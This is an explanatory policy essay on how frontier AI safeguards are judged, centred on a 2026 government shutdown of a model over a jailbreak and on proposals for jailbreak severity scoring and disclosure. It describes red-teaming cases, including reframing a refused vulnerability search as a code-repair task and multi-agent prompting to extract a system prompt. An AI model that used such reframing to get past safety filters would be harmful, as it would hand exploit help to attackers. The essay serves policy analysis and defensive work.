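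GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the framework's higher danger level, Critical, and it did so in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI couldn't rule out such capabilities and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. At this level, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI's response was milder. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused one type of training for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident, and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale work continued.

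On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had required these safeguards to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems. The framework did delay the release, but OpenAI defined the standard and judged its own compliance within a month of its warning. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government voluntarily. OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework.

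Anthropic's policy used more direct wording in 2025. For models that might help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected the reading that safeguards must be 100% effective, because the policy also provided for monitoring and rapid fixes, which would be unnecessary if safeguards never failed.

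In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it describes as voluntary, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The version in force since July (Anthropic, 2026) has separate parts for industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for Anthropic's safety work, and risk reports with external review. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

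Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Under version 3.0, when a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company must assess how robust its safeguards are. It presents the result as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. A governance body within the company must approve the safety case before general release.

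### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which broadly means the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. But *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify which evaluations provide meaningful evidence.

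In one study, researchers gave 18 models 1,188 test items, reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated work setting. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100 when each item was scored by the model's worst response instead of its average one. A provider could report either the average or the worst-case score as the result of its testing. Even the worst-case score probably overstates a model's safety, because the rewordings didn't adapt to the model's answers.

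The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to requiring robustness. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. They also promise not to release a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The provider first decides what is sufficient, and the European Commission can challenge that decision.

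California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. OpenAI uses a single document for both California and the EU. In it, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning.

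Congress has passed nothing comparable. When US officials began to doubt Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, they improvised and raised their concerns informally, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Transformer's *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release because it would require developers of advanced models to get approval first. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

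| Rule | What it demands | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Sufficient safeguards, with robustness as one of three routes | OpenAI's leadership, subject to its board |
| Anthropic's 2025 standard | Robustness to persistent misuse, meaning significant obstacles | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | A safety case that assesses robustness | A body within the company |
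| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing and reduction of risks | The provider, under Commission supervision |
| EU Code of Practice | Safeguards "sufficiently robust" under attack | The provider, under Commission supervision |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | A published framework that the developer follows | The developer |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before release | The federal government |

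No rule in force sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours for experts to find a universal jailbreak. The developer nearly always decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework". They want independent auditors to verify developers' claims using confidential information.

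Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second gives auditors deeper access and relies less on what the company says, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks. This is a serious problem for jailbreak tests, because a retrained classifier or a newly published attack can change the results within a day.

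### From red-team results to an estimate of risk

Whoever decides needs some way to get from "experts took 50 hours" to "the risk is acceptable". Clymer and colleagues' example of a safety case does this with what they call an uplift model. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer then estimates how many people would make that effort and how much more harm they could do with the model's help. A simplified version is

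expected attacks per year = N × s(c) × u

where N is the number of would-be misusers in a year, c is the cost of getting past the safeguards, s(c) is the share of those people who would pay it, and u is how much the model's help raises each one's chance of success. If the numbers from the earlier example, without a rival, describe one year, a cost of $14,000 gives 1,000 × 1% × 3% = 0.3 attacks.

If the developer's limit is 0.5 attacks a year, the model passes. But if 50 people, rather than 10, would pay $14,000, the estimate rises to 1.5 and the model fails. Red-teaming measures only c. The other quantities come from threat assessments, studies of how much the model helps novices, and a good deal of guesswork. The estimate is still useful because it shows which assumption the decision depends on, and the developer can update it when the red team finds a cheaper attack on the model.

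In 2025, Anthropic decided against giving a number, saying that it couldn't base one on solid real-world statistics. Its report makes a qualitative argument instead. A novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a weapon, so the main danger is a universal jailbreak that keeps working and leaves the model's abilities largely intact. In the public challenge of February 2025, the four people who got answers to all eight questions needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, they needed at least three more hours to get the eighth, which suggests that applying a jailbreak to a new question still took work.

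The argument also depends on how quickly the developer can block a jailbreak. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. If a project takes six weeks and each jailbreak lasts ten days, the attacker needs about five jailbreaks in a row. The ten days begin only when Anthropic learns of the jailbreak, so the company also pays people to report jailbreaks. Its bounty of up to $26,000 comes to at most $520 an hour for someone who takes 50 hours to find one.

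Anthropic acknowledges that the challenge tested earlier classifiers than the ones it deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so they may have been easier to beat. It also says the safeguards give less protection against someone who needs only a little help, because that person might get a complete plan in one sitting and carry it out without the model. Anthropic considered this less likely but wasn't confident.

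Safety cases for AI are still far less rigorous than those in older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an aspiration and as unlikely to match those for aviation or nuclear power easily, because new abilities emerge as models improve. The paper deals with training, not misuse by customers.

### GovAI's proposed standard for biology

Safety cases are hard to compare when each company chooses its own tests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes seven recommendations:

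1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the false positive rate.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, since access tiers and platforms may have different protections.
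4. Specify how the requirements become stricter as a model gives more biological help, even within a single capability tier.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever such a programme relaxes the restrictions on the model.

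The second recommendation would make the jailbreak tax part of the standard evidence. A jailbreak that takes ten hours to find and halves the model's accuracy is less worrying than one that takes the same time and leaves its accuracy unchanged, but an attack success rate alone would not distinguish them. The third would stop a company from using tests of its well-guarded chatbot to claim that a version with fewer safeguards is robust.

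These recommendations mostly concern what companies should report, so a developer could follow nearly all of them and still release a model that is easy to break. GovAI also suggests combining the results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given type of attacker. A regulator could then require one level for models that help novices and a higher one for models that help experts. To assign those levels, evaluators would also have to test access controls and post-release monitoring, which current evaluations mostly omit.

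## What happened when a government made jailbreak resistance a condition of release?

In June 2026, the US government imposed restrictions because officials believed someone had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after its release. There was no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was, and Anthropic and the government spent 18 days resolving the dispute.

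### Release and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

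A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak, which Anthropic disputed. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that he claimed to have got past the safeguards by prompting with several agents, and that he published what he described as the model's system prompt. Anthropic doesn't treat leaked system prompts as a security risk, since it publishes them itself.

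A finding by Amazon had much larger consequences. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns with senior officials on 11 June after the company's researchers got restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

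At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026) reports that he ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

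### What the Amazon researchers did

The best outside account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and has designed bug bounty programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic gave her a copy, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to repair the code instead, and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

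Anthropic describes the same work as a way of bypassing the safeguards. It says that Fable identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The two descriptions are compatible because a model has to find a flaw to repair it, and comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. A script that tests the repair may also need to trigger the flaw in the old version, in which case it is a simple exploit.

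The main disagreement is about how much this helps an attacker. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of security professionals similarly argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

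Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that these particular outputs added little danger, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could get the model to do. Researchers can easily check results on known and planted flaws, but those flaws may also be easy to find. A better test would use flaws that weaker models miss, and compare what Fable finds under the jailbreak with what Mythos 5 finds. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

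### The government's case

In his letter, Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but didn't explain why these models needed restricting. He later gave a general reason, saying officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A congressional letter of 18 June asked the department for the factual basis of that risk (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

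David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the government's fullest public defence. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused and the government acted reluctantly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

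The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model, and that nobody had told it of a national security threat before then. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Both accounts could be true if officials discussed the jailbreak in the earlier calls without describing it as a national security threat.

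Accounts of what the government wanted vary too. Sacks said the government demanded a fix for one jailbreak, but WIRED reported on 17 June that officials wanted guardrails impossible to circumvent. No leading model is known to meet that standard. Anthropic argued that even a rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to everyone.

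An administration official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic because other models on the market were less capable than Mythos and so didn't pose the same risk. The official said any future model at that level would have to go through the government before release. This is coherent, since a bypass matters more if the model behind the safeguards is more dangerous. But the case against Fable then depends on whether the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities, and Lutnick's letter contained no evidence that it did.

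Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards Fable had when the order took it offline. Strong safeguards could still be too weak for a model this capable, but officials would need to show why.

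### Other possible motives

Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. The Washington Examiner instead described suspicions that such a group had accessed Mythos 5, which would point to a failure of access control rather than of Fable's classifiers. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

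Others suspect retaliation. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports export limits on some frontier models, said that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised questions about whether security concerns were really behind the order. Sacks denied any connection. The order came a day after Jassy's reported warning, which fits Sacks's account, but the administration could have had a real security concern and still responded so broadly partly out of hostility.

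The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the main rule Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, whereas his order covered every foreign national. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers, but under its earlier guidance, potential access to technology isn't a release. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order partly on these grounds.

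### What changed before Fable returned

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government testing.

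The main technical change was a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. If officials did demand guardrails that nobody could circumvent, they later accepted a much weaker standard.

The 99% figure describes one known technique, so it has the same weakness as any other fixed test. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The shutdown cut the testing short, so more might have worked. 0DIN had counted 91 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, which suggests that Fable's original safeguards were a big improvement. But a classifier trained to stop the Amazon technique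 may not stop any of the other 11.

The new classifier may not deny attackers much, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore reduces the danger only where Fable would have done more than Opus.

The classifier makes Fable less useful to defenders. Moussouris had warned that developers couldn't remove this capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the repairs. After Fable returned, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that her prediction had come true. She wrote that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models. Anthropic hasn't said how many more false positives the classifier causes, so nobody outside the company can weigh the harm to defenders against the benefit.

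The resolution left the rules for the next dispute unclear. The law firm Spencer Fane called it a truce in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. Kessler saw an advantage in the precedent. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary route for showing models to the government before release, and he said companies now know his bureau has tools to restrict models if they don't follow it. This may persuade developers to cooperate, but Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it may also make them less open.

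### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores each jailbreak on four axes:

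- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the few answers that work.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
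- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and prompting skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they know it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores 0.

The evaluator adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, so a jailbreak that finds the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but is CJS-0 today.

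For other jailbreaks, evaluators can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. The ban on lowering the level makes it harder for a developer to explain away a high score.

### How well does the scale work?

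The Amazon jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 on this scale. If weaker models can do everything it demonstrated, the capability gain is zero and the other three axes don't matter. Anthropic therefore helped write a scale that would probably have classed the reason for its own shutdown as informational. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and the drafting partners include the company whose researchers reported the jailbreak. But the rating depends heavily on the capability gain score, and the rule against lowering a level offers no protection if the developer also decides whether that score is 0 or 1.

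The comparison with existing tools has another drawback, because those tools include other AI models. If a rival released a poorly guarded model that was as good at hacking as Fable, every hacking jailbreak of Fable would drop to CJS-0, even though attackers would be better equipped than before. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since blocking a Fable jailbreak would then gain little. But it is a bad way to judge whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, because the scores improve as other companies' safeguards get worse. Anthropic's 2025 standard for weapons risks avoided this problem by comparing models with the tools available in 2023. Reporting a second cybersecurity score, based on the tools available on a fixed date, would do the same.

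The discoverability score can also be misleading. An expert-level jailbreak scores lower if a trusted researcher finds it and keeps it secret than if it is on a public forum. But criminals may have found it independently, and the evaluator would have no way of knowing. The score therefore measures how easy the technique appears to be to obtain, which may change overnight without any change to the model.

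The scale would be more convincing if people outside the companies could reproduce its scores. Several teams could grade the same set of jailbreaks separately, using the same list of existing tools, and compare the results. If their scores often differed by a level, a government would have little reason to rely on a developer's own score. Governments would still have to decide which level justifies taking a model offline.

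### Reporting a jailbreak

Anthropic also launched an unpaid programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researcher Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI call it unusually open in their August article for AI Frontiers. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

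Researchers have fewer options for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes, but researchers must be accepted and sign an NDA. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose even jailbreaks it has fixed, unless it consents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that its cybersecurity reporting was credible.

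Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe the jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding, because a record that they knew of a danger could help prove negligence.

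They accept that some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help criminals. They propose that NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after the developer fixes the jailbreak or a set period passes. Researchers should also be free to inform governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their criteria for grading jailbreaks, and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

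In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak report, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem. It would then publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long fixes take. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. Participation is still voluntary for developers.

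A time limit suits software flaws better than jailbreaks. A patch can often remove a software flaw completely, but a developer may block one wording of a jailbreak and leave the underlying method working. Publishing the method after a partial fix would help attackers, so the clearinghouse would have to test variations before it agreed that the problem was solved.

Even so, a clearinghouse could have helped in June. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and the two sides then argued about its severity in phone calls and public posts. A clearinghouse would have given both sides the same written report, including a severity grade from someone who neither sold the model nor had the power to ban it.
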